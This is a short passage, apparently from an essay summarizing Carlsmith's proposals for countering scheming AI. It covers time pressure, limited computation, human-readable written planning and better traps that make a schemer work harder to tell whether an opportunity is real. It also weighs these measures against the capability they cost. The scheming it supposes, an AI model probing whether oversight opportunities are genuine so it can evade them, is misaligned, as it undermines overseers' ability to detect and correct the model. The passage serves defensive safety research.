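Developers can penalize extra reasoning themselves instead of relying on a built-in bias against it. Carlsmith suggests putting models under time pressure, limiting their computation and making them plan in writing that people can read. He also suggests better traps, which would force a schemer to spend more effort checking whether an opportunity is real. These measures work at least partly through reward, so they could help even if gradient descent has no preference for speed. But they can also make models worse at their work, and some come close to simply using less capable models.
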